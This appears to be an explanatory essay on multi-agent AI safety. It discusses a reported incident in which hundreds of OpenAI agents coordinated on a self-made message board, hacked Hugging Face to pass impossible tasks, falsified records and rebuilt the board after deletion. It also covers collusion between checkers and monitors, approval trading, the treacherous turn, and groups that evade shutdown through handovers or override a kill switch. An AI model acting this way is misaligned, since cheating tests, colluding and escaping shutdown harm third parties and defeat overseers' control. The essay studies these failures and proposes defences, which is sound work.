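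### How much the investigation can support

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from what the three published. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of computation that OpenAI provided for free. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

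They had about 1,300 transcripts, which seem to cover most of what happened on the board. They looked for the agents that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages and found the sender of all but one, though a few of the matches were only likely. The later visit gave them much fuller coverage than their second, when their selection had contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

The interpretation is less certain than the counts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators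 can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific sign of it.

Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

The findings on the size of the board and the spread of the attack are fairly reliable. The table of reasons is less reliable because the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would show only the reasons that agents wrote down, which may not be why they acted.

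### Did the agents influence each other?

The simplest explanation for why so many of the agents joined is that they drew each other in. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of the causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence over long periods. Anderson thinks the bad behaviour spread through the swarm as agents saw what their peers were doing.

Near-identical agents may instead have had the same idea separately, so two agents doing the same thing does not prove that one followed the other. This happened with another invention on the board, a personal mailbox. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and about five hours later a second agent came up with the same device, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent later read one of these mailboxes and deliberately copied it.

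The timing of the attack suggests that the agents influenced one another. They had started on different days and were working on different projects, yet hundreds switched to Hugging Face within hours of one posted result. If each had arrived at the idea alone, the switches should have been spread over several days.

In the conformity experiments, however, agents saw only what others had chosen. Here they also received a method that worked, so even an agent indifferent to the majority would have had a reason to use it. In the table, 97 of the 100 agents wanted information about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping peers and 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour. Information probably drew in more agents than example or instruction did, although the remark about "peers doing it" shows that other agents' example had some influence.

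A researcher could separate these effects by giving some agents the same credentials and method but no sign of other agents, and comparing them with agents that also see hundreds of others at work. The investigators couldn't run this experiment on the model that most of the attackers used, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

### Did the board attract agents that were already cheating?

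Agents found the board mostly by exploring a service they were supposed to use only for installing software. An agent making progress on its task had little reason to explore it. Anderson points out that the agents that found the board were probably already misbehaving to some extent, which may have made them easier to persuade.

OpenAI's figures support him. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer also tended to join the board more often.

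The 90% figure describes only agents that had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it for hours, so it would be badly wrong to conclude that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company whenever their peers did. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% reached the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack.

OpenAI reports that in May an individual agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a missing file. So an agent could take a first step of this kind before the July board existed.

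Selection explains who was on the board, but not why its members, who had spent days on other ways of cheating, turned to another company's systems on the same morning. Both explanations can be true. Impossible tasks may have brought the agents together, and a shared discovery may have led them to the same target.

### Did training teach them to defer?

OpenAI trains its leading models to split up work by launching subagents and exchanging messages with them through an official tool. It had also trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. An agent with this training might treat a stranger's request on a message board like an instruction from an orchestrator.

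According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training was important in making its agents defer to others. In its technical report, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that agents learned that collaborating was useful, and then collaborated through channels that nobody had provided. In rare cases this happened during training even when the official tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

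That is evidence that training made agents more willing to collaborate. The evidence of deference is weaker. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective", and many accepted assignments from a coordinator that nobody had appointed. But agents also stalled, bargained over risks, vetoed each other's plans and often chose their own part of the work without waiting for an order. Agents that had learned a simple rule to obey would probably have done less of this.

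A smaller case shows that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's agents. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described what agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done in its cybersecurity tests. By Anderson's account, they coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. One also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less egregious than in the OpenAI case. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, so the case is consistent with the training explanation but can't confirm it.

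A better test would compare two versions of a model, one with the collaboration training and one without. While working on a task, each would come across a board where a stranger asks for help with something else. If only the trained version dropped its own task, the training would be the likely cause. Researchers could also present the same request as an order, as a suggestion and as plain information. A model that responded mainly to the order would be deferring, while one that responded equally to all three would be acting on the information.

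Why the agents joined matters to developers because the remedies differ. If the agents defer too much, developers can train them to check who is entitled to give them work. That training would not remove the motive if the agents joined because the method looked useful for cheating.

### Was the swarm a group agent?

The board arguably met List's definition, which requires only something that works as beliefs and goals, and action guided by them. Its members wanted a general way to pass and acted on a shared picture of the scorer, which newcomers picked up from messages and files. This picture was wrong about the check on their records, but it explains several days of work by hundreds of agents. It outlasted the agents that first formed it because they left notes.

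Jørgensen and colleagues would ask whether it helps to treat the whole board as one decision-maker. That description predicts the switch to Hugging Face quite well, since the group moved its effort to whatever looked most promising. A simpler description, in which many agents each want to pass a task and share what they find, also predicts the switch quite well.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions about sacrifice and waste. A single decision-maker that valued all the tasks equally would give up one member's good prospects whenever the others gained more in total. The agent that withdrew its own experiment weighed the gains and losses from its own point of view. A single decision-maker would also not keep overwriting its own files or give itself 40 seconds to object to a plan. The simpler description fits these cases slightly better, but they are anecdotes, and the investigators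 did not set out to test this.

The board does not meet Pettit's stricter standard because it had no authorised voice, although most members acquiesced in its projects. A signature proved which agent had written a message, but it did not prove that the others had agreed to be bound by it. If Hugging Face had discovered the board and offered a truce, no member could have accepted for the others.

The board therefore seems to have been a group agent only in List's undemanding sense. That was enough for hundreds of agents to direct their efforts at one company. It also means an overseer could not have counted on finding a leader to negotiate with or remove.

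### Whether such groups grow more ambitious

Anderson argues that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, and will be more dangerous as a result. He says his core argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk of a takeover by agent swarms. The argument's three parts cover how groups form, how they change and which survive.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computation, access and help than it has, so it is more likely to look for allies. Suppose that 10 agents in 1,000 have ambitious goals, and that half of them get stuck and seek help, while only 5% of the other 990 do. Ambitious agents are then about 5 of the 55 seeking help, or 9%, though they are only 1% of all agents. If better models reduce the share of ordinary agents that get stuck to 0.5%, while half of the ambitious ones still do, ambitious agents make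 up half of those seeking help. Anderson therefore expects this overrepresentation to increase as capabilities grow.

The argument assumes that agents get stuck because they are ambitious. On the July board, they were stuck because someone had given them impossible tasks. Better models can't do these tasks either, and may work on them for longer. If 2% of the ordinary agents in the example always have such a task and look for help, the ambitious share can't rise much above a fifth, however capable the models become.

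The argument about drift is that if members of a group occasionally acquire new goals, those with more ambitious goals will seek more influence and try harder to spread them, so the group's goals can change. Anderson calls this more speculative and acknowledges that the OpenAI swarm did not behave this way and kept to the unambitious aim of getting past its tests. When the coordinator's assigned agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they had to attack, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack.

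A plausible reason for this stability is that nearly everyone on the board wanted to pass a task. Proposals that helped with passing were useful to all of them, and a grander proposal would have taken time without bringing them closer to a pass. Drift seems more likely in a group whose members have no pressing task of their own, or have given up on the one they had.

The range of means did grow. Two thirds of the agents in the table wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and some wanted to make the collective more capable without a particular use in mind. The agents only wanted to pass a test, but that did not reduce Hugging Face's losses. A developer watching for grand ambitions would have missed this group because its stated goal was almost trivial.

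The last part of the argument is that if developers or accidents keep destroying such groups, those with the most persistent goals should survive. As evidence, Anderson says that OpenAI cleared the first message board without detecting it, and the agents later set up another. According to OpenAI, however, staff had recognised on 27 June that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of this.

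It is also doubtful that the same group survived. The agent that founded the July board did not know about another board started a few hours earlier, let alone the one from May. The model may have carried over a habit, since OpenAI says that it trained the research model while the May board existed. In that case, training reinforced agents that had gained from improvised channels. This selected for a willingness to form groups, which is different from selecting for ambitious goals.

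Later events fit Anderson's argument better. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages as earlier agents had. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain powerful access to the company's systems. The group's practices and tools had outlasted its members and passed to agents that had no part in creating the group, but nothing reported so far shows that these agents also inherited a larger goal.

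To test for drift directly, researchers could let agents with ordinary tasks share a board in a sealed environment, give one agent an additional, more ambitious goal, and count how many others adopt it. For comparison, they would give an agent on a second board an additional goal that is just as new but modest. If the ambitious goal spread no further than the modest one, the argument about drift would be much weaker, at least for that model.

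## Organisation as a means of control

The agents on the July message board made up rules for working together, but none of those rules protected Hugging Face. A developer could instead set a group's rules in advance, so that the group behaves acceptably even if some of its members don't. Bostrom calls this institution design and discusses it in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, on giving an AI system the right values.

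### What organisation adds to motives

Bostrom starts with the example of firms and states, whose behaviour depends on how they are organised as well as on what their members want. A dictatorship may act as if it had the dictator's will, and a democracy may act on something like an average of its members' wills. An organisation can even act in ways that every member hates. Bostrom imagines a totalitarian state that all its citizens would like to overthrow. It survives because it stops them from coordinating a revolt, and anyone who rebels alone ends up worse off than by complying.

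A developer could use the same effect for a better purpose. Suppose ten agents handle a company's payments, and the payment software won't make a large transfer until three other agents, picked at random, have approved it. One agent wants to steal, and five of the other nine would approve the theft. It would succeed only if all three reviewers came from those five, which happens about 12% of the time. If the agent loses its permissions after a failed theft, it may do better by working honestly, so the rule can change what the group does without changing what any agent wants.

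Bostrom distinguishes institution design from relying on the surrounding society to keep an AI system in check. Institution design works inside one system, so a single developer could use it even if the outside world is badly governed.

### Making some members smarter while the others watch

Bostrom thinks institution design is most plausible when the members already have decent motives and the danger is that making them smarter will spoil those motives. His example uses emulations, computer programs that copy a human brain.

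In Bostrom's example, a developer has 100 well-motivated emulations and a change that should help them think better. The developer applies the change to five of them, and a panel drawn from the other 95 studies the five. If the panel is satisfied that the change hasn't corrupted them, the developer applies it to the rest and repeats the process with the next change. If the panel finds corruption, the five get no further enhancements and the group keeps them out of important decisions. The group readmits them only once the whole system has advanced far enough to do so safely.

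Many small steps could add up to a very large gain in ability, but at each step the judges are only slightly less able than the members they judge. Without the panel, human developers would eventually have to judge minds far more able than their own.

A company could copy the outline of this scheme with language models. It could run five of its 100 agents on a new model and leave all the important permissions with the 95 agents on the old model until those had examined the new agents' work. But an emulation starts with a person's motives, and the panel only has to check that it still has them. A newly trained model may never have had good motives, so the panel has to find out what motives it has. Bostrom says that the approach could in principle work for AI systems, and that emulations would be easier to control this way in some respects and harder in others.

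### What the scheme has to assume

The scheme needs three premises, which Bostrom doesn't number:

1. Members can judge colleagues who are somewhat abler than themselves.
2. Members don't collude, either among the enhanced or between the enhanced and the panel.
3. The structure keeps working as the group becomes more capable.

Bostrom's main doubt about the first premise is that the scheme can be no safer than the panel's tests. Earlier in the book, he describes the "treacherous turn". A system with bad goals that is clever enough to know it is weak will behave well to gain trust and power, then act on its real goals once nobody can stop it. A panel that watches an enhanced member behave well for a month can't tell whether the member has good goals or is hiding bad ones until it is more powerful.

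Small errors also add up over many steps. If each enhancement has a 10% chance of corrupting those who receive it, and the panel catches nine out of ten corruptions, each step has a 1% chance of an unnoticed corruption. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one is about 40%. One may be enough to corrupt the whole group, because the change reaches everyone, including the members who will judge the next enhancement.

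Larger steps would mean fewer checks that could fail, but each overseer would have to judge a system further above its own ability. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this trade-off by treating each check as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it, with both rated like chess players. It estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each newly approved system overseeing the next, when the final system is rated 400 points above the first overseer. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about one point in eleven games. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for a debating game and 10% for a game about finding flaws deliberately hidden in code.

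These figures apply only if the stronger system is an opponent. If the enhancements leave the members well-motivated, nobody is trying to fool the panel and its task is far easier. The estimates therefore show the risk of relying on the panel to catch corruption, not how likely corruption is. They also come from simple games. A real panel could run an enhanced member through the same situation hundreds of times and compare it with a stored copy from before the change, which a human appointments committee cannot do.

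Bostrom relies on corrupted members being few and on the structure around them, but says only that this would "hopefully" stop them from colluding to seize power. Outnumbering them may offer little protection by itself. Five members out of 100 have 5% of the votes, but if each does twenty times as much useful work as an ordinary member, they do just over half of the group's work. The others might find it hard to overrule them and even harder to check their work, which is another reason for the steps to be small.

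If the five are copies corrupted in the same way, they might act together without needing to negotiate, like one of Bostrom's superorganisms. The panel may also be weak if its members are copies, since similar reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

Bostrom warns that social incentives stop working on an agent that has become powerful enough to ignore everyone else. A collective's internal structure has the same limit, because a rule that excludes a member from decisions means little if that member can take over the computers that enforce the rule.

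The agents may also abandon the structure without revolting. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI was still presenting groups of agents in 2025 as strict architectures with formal hierarchies, while its newer agents create their own structures to suit the task. That flexibility helps them work, but it could also lead them to drop a supervisory panel, because such a panel slows the task down. To survive, Bostrom's scheme must let agents reorganise their work without letting them change how they are supervised.

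Given these doubts, Bostrom presents institution design as an extra safeguard for members whose motives are already good, and as an idea that deserves more study. Shen and colleagues found that common organisational forms made little difference to ethics, which supports this caution, although none of those forms included a panel with power to exclude members.

### Many services instead of one agent

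Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would avoid building the powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that people get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services instead. Each service accepts a defined task, uses limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. It may be far better than any person at its task, but it has no project of its own that continues afterwards.

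A city that needs a new bridge could use one service to produce twenty designs and separate services to estimate their costs, look for structural weaknesses and predict the effect on traffic. Officials would then compare the results and choose. No service would manage the whole project, and none would gain anything if the city picked a particular design. Drexler argues that people could automate even AI research this way, with services that design, train and test other services, so that AI improves quickly without any single system improving itself.

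Some critics doubt that people will be content with services. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which can act will outperform systems that only answer, because they can choose what to investigate and learn from the results. They are also more useful to buyers, since nobody has to carry out their advice. If this is right, the city will soon want a service that manages the bridge project from start to finish. Drexler allows for services that act, as long as people limit their tasks. The disagreement is about whether companies will keep those limits when removing them is profitable.

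The July attack shows that giving each agent a bounded task isn't enough. Each agent had one program to break into, but the agents stopped being separate services once they could leave messages for others and run for days. In the bridge example, the city would have to check both that the design service has a narrow job and that it can't reach the cost service through a shared file store.

### Would capable systems find common cause?

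Dividing work among services also creates a way to check it. If one system proposes a design and others look for faults, people may be able to use systems they don't fully trust. The danger is that the checkers will collude with the designer.

Drexler argues in the 2019 report, and again in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), that people can prevent this by choosing systems with different knowledge, goals and training histories. Successful deception usually requires every system that could expose it to join in, which is difficult for systems that differ in these ways. It is harder still if they can't communicate and keep no memory between tasks, because then they can't build trust or punish a system that defects.

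A simple model shows when collusion would break down. Let *n* checkers each see the same hidden fault. A checker that reports it earns a reward *R*. If every checker stays silent, each later receives a share *G* of what the designer gains. A checker that thinks each of the others will independently stay silent with probability *p* does better to report when

$$R > p^{\,n-1} G$$

With *R* at 10, *G* at 100 and *p* at 0.9, a checker with four others can still expect about 66 from staying silent, compared with 10 from reporting. Reporting becomes the better choice once there are at least 22 others. Each checker can work out that the others face the same choice, so *p* falls and the collusion breaks down.

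But if every checker is certain that the others will stay silent, *p* is 1 and silence is worth 100 however many checkers there are, so adding more achieves nothing. The differences in knowledge and history that Drexler describes are meant to make that certainty impossible.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they can understand and verify each other's commitments, while people can't take part in such deals.

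In his example, one system designs a very advanced machine and another checks the design. One secretly wants paperclips and the other staples, so they have no goal in common. The designer could still include a mechanism that would later divide the world's resources between them. A checker that is intelligent enough would notice this offer and approve the design, but the human supervisors would not notice it. The systems need no separate communication channel, because the checker can find the offer in the design itself.

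This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that both systems care about what happens long after their task ends. A service that aims only to finish the current review, which is the kind Drexler proposes building, would have no reason to accept an offer of half the world. The second is that the checker is confident that the designer's offer is real and that no other checker will report it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to gain this confidence by reasoning about each other's code, which nobody can test at present.

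Evidence from existing agents is inconclusive. Sellers' agents have matched prices without any private channel, but they met repeatedly and could see each other's offers, which Drexler would forbid. The agents in July each wanted to pass a different task and still cooperated on a large scale, so separate tasks don't guarantee separate interests. But most of those agents ran on similar models from the same developer, and they could talk freely.

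OpenAI's practice of training models to collaborate may also be making models' training histories less separate. Two models trained this way could both tend to help fellow agents during a review. A buyer who follows Drexler's advice would need to ask how each developer trained its model, because developers don't always publish that.

A useful experiment would give a checker from a different company work with a hidden fault, and vary whether the checker gains anything by staying silent. The cases where it gains nothing would show how often it simply misses the fault, which isn't collusion. If the checker stayed silent about equally often in both cases as both models became more capable, Drexler's case would be much stronger. If having something to gain made it silent more often as capability rose, even when the models had different developers and exchanged no messages, the critics would have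 the better evidence.

Developers can already test the checkers they use. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had one copy of GPT-4 write programs that might contain deliberate flaws and another copy monitor them, assuming the two might collude. Developers can counter collusion by slipping in programs whose flaws they already know about. A monitor that lets one in five of these through has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once in 20. The method works only if the monitor can't tell planted flaws from real ones, which becomes harder to ensure as monitors improve.

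### Laws in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson relies on institutions even more than Bostrom does. *Superintelligence 22*, another set of notes for the reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Hanson favours designing institutions instead of worrying about values.

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree looks for reasonable prices and laws that protect people from theft and violence, rather than studying how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people could live well beside far more capable robots if the same law keeps the peace among robots and between robots and humans. Robbing humans would then endanger the law that the robots themselves need.

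The weak point is the assumption that the same laws would cover humans and AI systems. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences might have excellent laws among themselves and not count humans as parties to them. A foreign retiree is protected partly because the locals can't easily pass a law that strips only foreigners of their savings without alarming each other. It is unclear whether AI systems would see any such danger in excluding humans.

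Recent proposals focus more on the agents that companies are deploying now than on a distant society of robots. Ben Bariach and Harry Law begin *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) with a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and come home with a full catch, so fewer captains may heed the next warning. Bariach and Law fear that well-aligned agents will be in the position of the ninety boats, because agents don't yet have an equivalent of the norms, reputations and laws that give people a reason for restraint. They want as much serious investment in the conditions and incentives that agents share as in the alignment of each model.

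Suppose the catch in this example is worth $2,000 and the fine is $10,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is $1,000, so a captain who cares only about money ignores the warning. At 30%, the expected fine is $3,000, and the same captain turns back. The captains who spared the whales out of sympathy would have done so at either rate, but at 30% they no longer lose business to the rest. Good values and enforcement therefore support each other, and individual agents' alignment still matters where inspectors can't reach.

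### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how enforcement might work in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent might plan the work, others might find and read company filings, and another might write and run the calculations. A developer could test each agent separately without discovering that together they can do much more.

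They propose putting such agents in a "sandbox economy", a market that its operators can separate from the ordinary economy and whose rules apply to every transaction. The table lists some of these rules and what could go wrong without them.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A barrier around the market, with controlled exits | Harm spreads to people and systems outside |
| A lasting identity for each agent, linked to an owner | An agent cheats and comes back under a new name |
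| Records of past conduct that others can consult | Honest agents can't tell whom to trust |
| Charges for costs that agents impose on others | Agents overload a resource that all of them need |
| Automatic halts when activity looks abnormal | Errors spread faster than people can react |
| Limits on how much power a cluster of agents can gain | One cluster becomes too strong for the others to check |

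Some of these rules work only in combination. Reputation needs lasting identity, because otherwise an agent could escape a record of bad conduct by taking a new name. Understanding AI warns that agents trained to collaborate with their peers may let a stranger's agent on the internet turn them against their own users. Identity helps here too, because an agent that can check who another agent works for has at least some basis for refusing to cooperate.

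Automatic halts resemble the circuit breakers of stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall sharply. The operators have to choose the trigger in advance. If it is too sensitive, agents could learn to set it off to harm a competitor, and if it is too lax, the halt comes after the damage is done.

Tomašev and colleagues add other safeguards to the market because any one layer may fail. They want each agent to meet basic safety standards before it enters the market, people and software to watch for dangerous combinations of abilities, and the law to settle who is liable for harm.

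The proposal is an untested design, and its hardest requirement is the barrier. The owners of useful agents may prefer to trade outside it, where there are no charges or halts. The agents may also find ways to deal with each other that aren't transactions. In July, the agents turned a service for installing software into a meeting place, and rules about prices and contracts would not have applied to it.

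### Giving agents offices to fill

In their essay *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the sociologist James Evans, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect advanced AI to resemble a growing city more than a single enormous mind. Developers now align models largely by having people rate their answers, which involves one model and one person at a time. Evans and his co-authors think this method is inadequate for societies of agents, and want developers to build institutions as well.

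One proposal is to organise agents like a courtroom. A court can function although its judges, lawyers and jurors keep changing, because each role has its own duties and limits, no matter who fills it. Agents could have similar roles under written protocols, so that the system depends less on the character of any one agent. This is meant to prevent an agent from judging its own work or gathering several powers at once.

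They apply the idea to governments too. A labour department might use its own AI system to check whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court might use one to examine a system that another part of government uses. These public systems would deliberately put values such as fairness and due process first. This is a remedy for a different failure, in which regulators have too little capacity to understand the AI systems they regulate.

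The courtroom comparison fits AI imperfectly because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer are different people with careers of their own to protect. If copies of one model play the prosecutor, the defence and the judge, the roles are formally separate, but all three may overlook the same argument. Requiring the judge to hear both sides doesn't make it capable of seeing what is wrong with them. Evans and his co-authors would therefore need something like Drexler's differences between systems for their checks to work.

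### When approval becomes a currency

In Hugging Face's PyBot experiment of November 2026, hundreds of agents exchanged about 175,000 messages. The limits that Hugging Face enforced from outside held, but when agents needed one another's approval, they traded approvals.

Limits enforced from outside the system are a form of containment. If a company's bank refuses any payment above $500, a larger payment will fail even if every agent thinks the limit is foolish. An approval rule is different because software can enforce only part of it. Software can block a change until two agents have approved it, but can't ensure that they read the change first.

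Some invented figures illustrate how much trading approvals could weaken review. If a careful reviewer catches a harmful change 70% of the time and two reviewers work independently, only 9% of harmful changes get past both. If a fifth of all approvals are part of a trade, in which neither reviewer looks at the change, that share rises to about 27%. The record would still contain two approvals for every change, so an overseer who checked only that the agents had followed the rule would find nothing wrong.

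Each trade can look reasonable to the agents involved. An agent needs approvals to finish its task, and it can offer its own in return with almost no effort. The trades don't require any agent to have the goal of getting harmful changes passed. This collusion is weaker and more ordinary than the kind Yudkowsky describes, and it requires neither superintelligence nor secret goals.

Random assignment of reviewers would make it harder for two agents to trade approvals. In a group of 300, the chance that an agent's reviewer is a particular partner is one in 299, so an agent could rarely return a favour. But the agents could still settle into a general custom of approving everything, from which they all benefit. Planted faults would expose that custom, and a penalty for approving them would give reviewers a reason to read the work. An outside limit could then enforce the penalty by removing the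 reviewer's right to approve, whether or not the other agents agreed.

Bostrom's scheme also contains both kinds of rule. Excluding corrupted members from important decisions can be a binding limit if the developer controls the permissions. Deciding who is corrupted depends on the panel's judgement, which PyBot suggests could fail even without corruption. Panel members who hope to receive the next enhancement might approve each other's enhancements generously.

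A group can't rely on binding limits alone, because people can write them only for things that software can measure. A bank can block payments above $500, but to block loan offers that are unfair to poor customers, someone must first turn unfairness into a test, and an agent may pass the test while treating the customers just as badly. For decisions like that, the group needs someone's judgement.

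A developer can still limit the harm from a bad judgement. For example, software could release an approved change to 1% of users first, and undo it automatically if complaints or errors rise. This would protect the other 99% from a fault even if the agents who approved the change had not read it. However, it only works for faults that appear quickly. The harm from an unfair loan might appear two years later, so a company would want people, or reviewers with nothing to trade, to check changes that could cause such delayed harm before any user receives them.

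## Correcting and stopping a group

Outside limits can hold even when a group's members ignore them, but people also need to be able to change a group's instructions or end its work. The hospital agents that replaced each other each obeyed an order to stop, but the group kept going. A group can also keep going when agents hand their work to others before stopping.

### Three obedient agents

Suppose three agents are moving a company's customer records to a new system. They have instructions to hand unfinished work to another agent before shutting down, so that nothing gets lost. The software also starts an idle agent whenever a task reaches its inbox. A manager cancels the project and orders each agent in turn to stop. Agent 1 passes its work to Agent 2 and shuts down. Agent 2 passes both shares to Agent 3. Agent 3 passes everything to Agent 1, which the software starts again, so the transfer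 continues even though every agent obeyed the order.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks not only that agents obey, but also that they don't try to get themselves shut down and that they otherwise pursue their goals competently. The three agents meet these conditions too, so applying this stricter definition to one agent at a time doesn't reveal the problem either.

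A group is corrigible only if its work as a whole stops or changes when someone with authority orders it to, and stays stopped or changed. This includes any work that passes through other agents, replacements or shared files. Not every member has to obey. If one of three agents ignored the order but the other two locked it out before shutting down, the project would still end.

The manager could order all three agents to stop at the same moment, with the order staying in force until someone lifts it. Otherwise, the software would start the agents again when handovers reached their inboxes. The project then ends, but some customers may have half their records in each system.

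The manager also needs a way to reach every agent. If each agent independently receives an order 99.9% of the time, the order almost always reaches everyone in a group of three, but it reaches everyone in a group of 1,200 only about 30% of the time. Under the handover rule, a single agent that misses the order could inherit everyone's work.

A ban on handovers would let the manager stop the agents one at a time, but an agent that stopped for routine maintenance would also drop its work. The company could have agents put unfinished work in a queue that only a person can release. This would preserve the work, but someone would have to spend time releasing it at every routine stop.

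Shared memory can undo either remedy. Suppose the agents kept a to-do list in a shared folder. A week after the project ends, an agent started for another job finds the list and resumes moving records. Deleting the list prevents this but destroys the only account of which records have moved. Letting only people open the list would be better. Clearing memory is less effective while agents are still running. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after the company had erased it.

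Corrections can fail in the same way. If the manager tells Agent 1 to leave closed accounts alone, Agent 1 may comply until it next hands over its work. Its colleague then reads older notes with instructions to move every account, so the notes need correcting as well as the agents.

### Why two agents might stop asking permission

The handovers continue because of a badly chosen rule. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group can also escape oversight because of its members' incentives. It extends a 2017 model in which one agent can act without permission, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off.

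The person knows the action's true value *u*, but sometimes makes mistakes. They approve the action with probability

$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a higher *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

The agent has only a belief about *u*, and it counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as its other two options. When its belief is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, that is true exactly when

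$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An unsure agent gains more from the person's knowledge than it loses from the person's mistakes, while a confident agent expects to lose more than it gains. When *σ* and *β* both equal 1, the agent waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues define corrigibility for several agents using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent would do at least as well by waiting. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others have switched off.

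The main example has two agents that each control an advertising campaign, under one marketing manager with a kill switch. Each agent can launch its campaign and override the switch, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times what Agent 1's campaign would have earned alone plus 0.6 times what Agent 2's would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The table shows what Agent 1 expects from each combination of choices, followed by what Agent 2 expects.

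| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 scraps its campaign, Agent 1 slightly prefers asking the manager, with an expected payoff of 0.49, to launching, with 0.48. But if Agent 2 launches, Agent 1 expects to lose 0.10 by launching and 0.18 by asking, because asking would let the manager run only Agent 2's campaign, which Agent 1 thinks is the bad one. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, so the only equilibrium is for both to launch without permission.

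The result doesn't depend on the example's narrow margin of 0.01. If each agent values its own campaign at *m* and the other's at −*m*, the formulas in the paper imply that both launching is an equilibrium whenever *m* is above 0.3. Each agent is individually corrigible for *m* up to 0.5.

### When corrigibility carries over

Corrigibility does carry over from the agents to the group if the values of their actions simply add up. The proof relies on a property of the manager's choice rule. When values add,

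$$e^{(u_1+u_2)/\beta} = e^{u_1/\beta}\, e^{u_2/\beta}$$

so choosing among both campaigns, either one or neither is equivalent to making two separate decisions. Whatever Agent 2 does then adds the same amount to each of Agent 1's options, which can't change which option is best. The argument works for any number of agents and any beliefs with well-defined averages. In the example, giving each campaign its own budget could make the values add up.

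In other cases, one can check what an agent adds to the result. If *f* is the value of both actions together, Agent 1 will wait while Agent 2 acts exactly when its contribution

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

passes the test for a single agent. With the shared budget, *z* is 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> − 0.4*u*<sub>2</sub>. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16 and it fails. The shared budget makes its contribution less uncertain, and its low opinion of the other campaign makes that contribution look more valuable.

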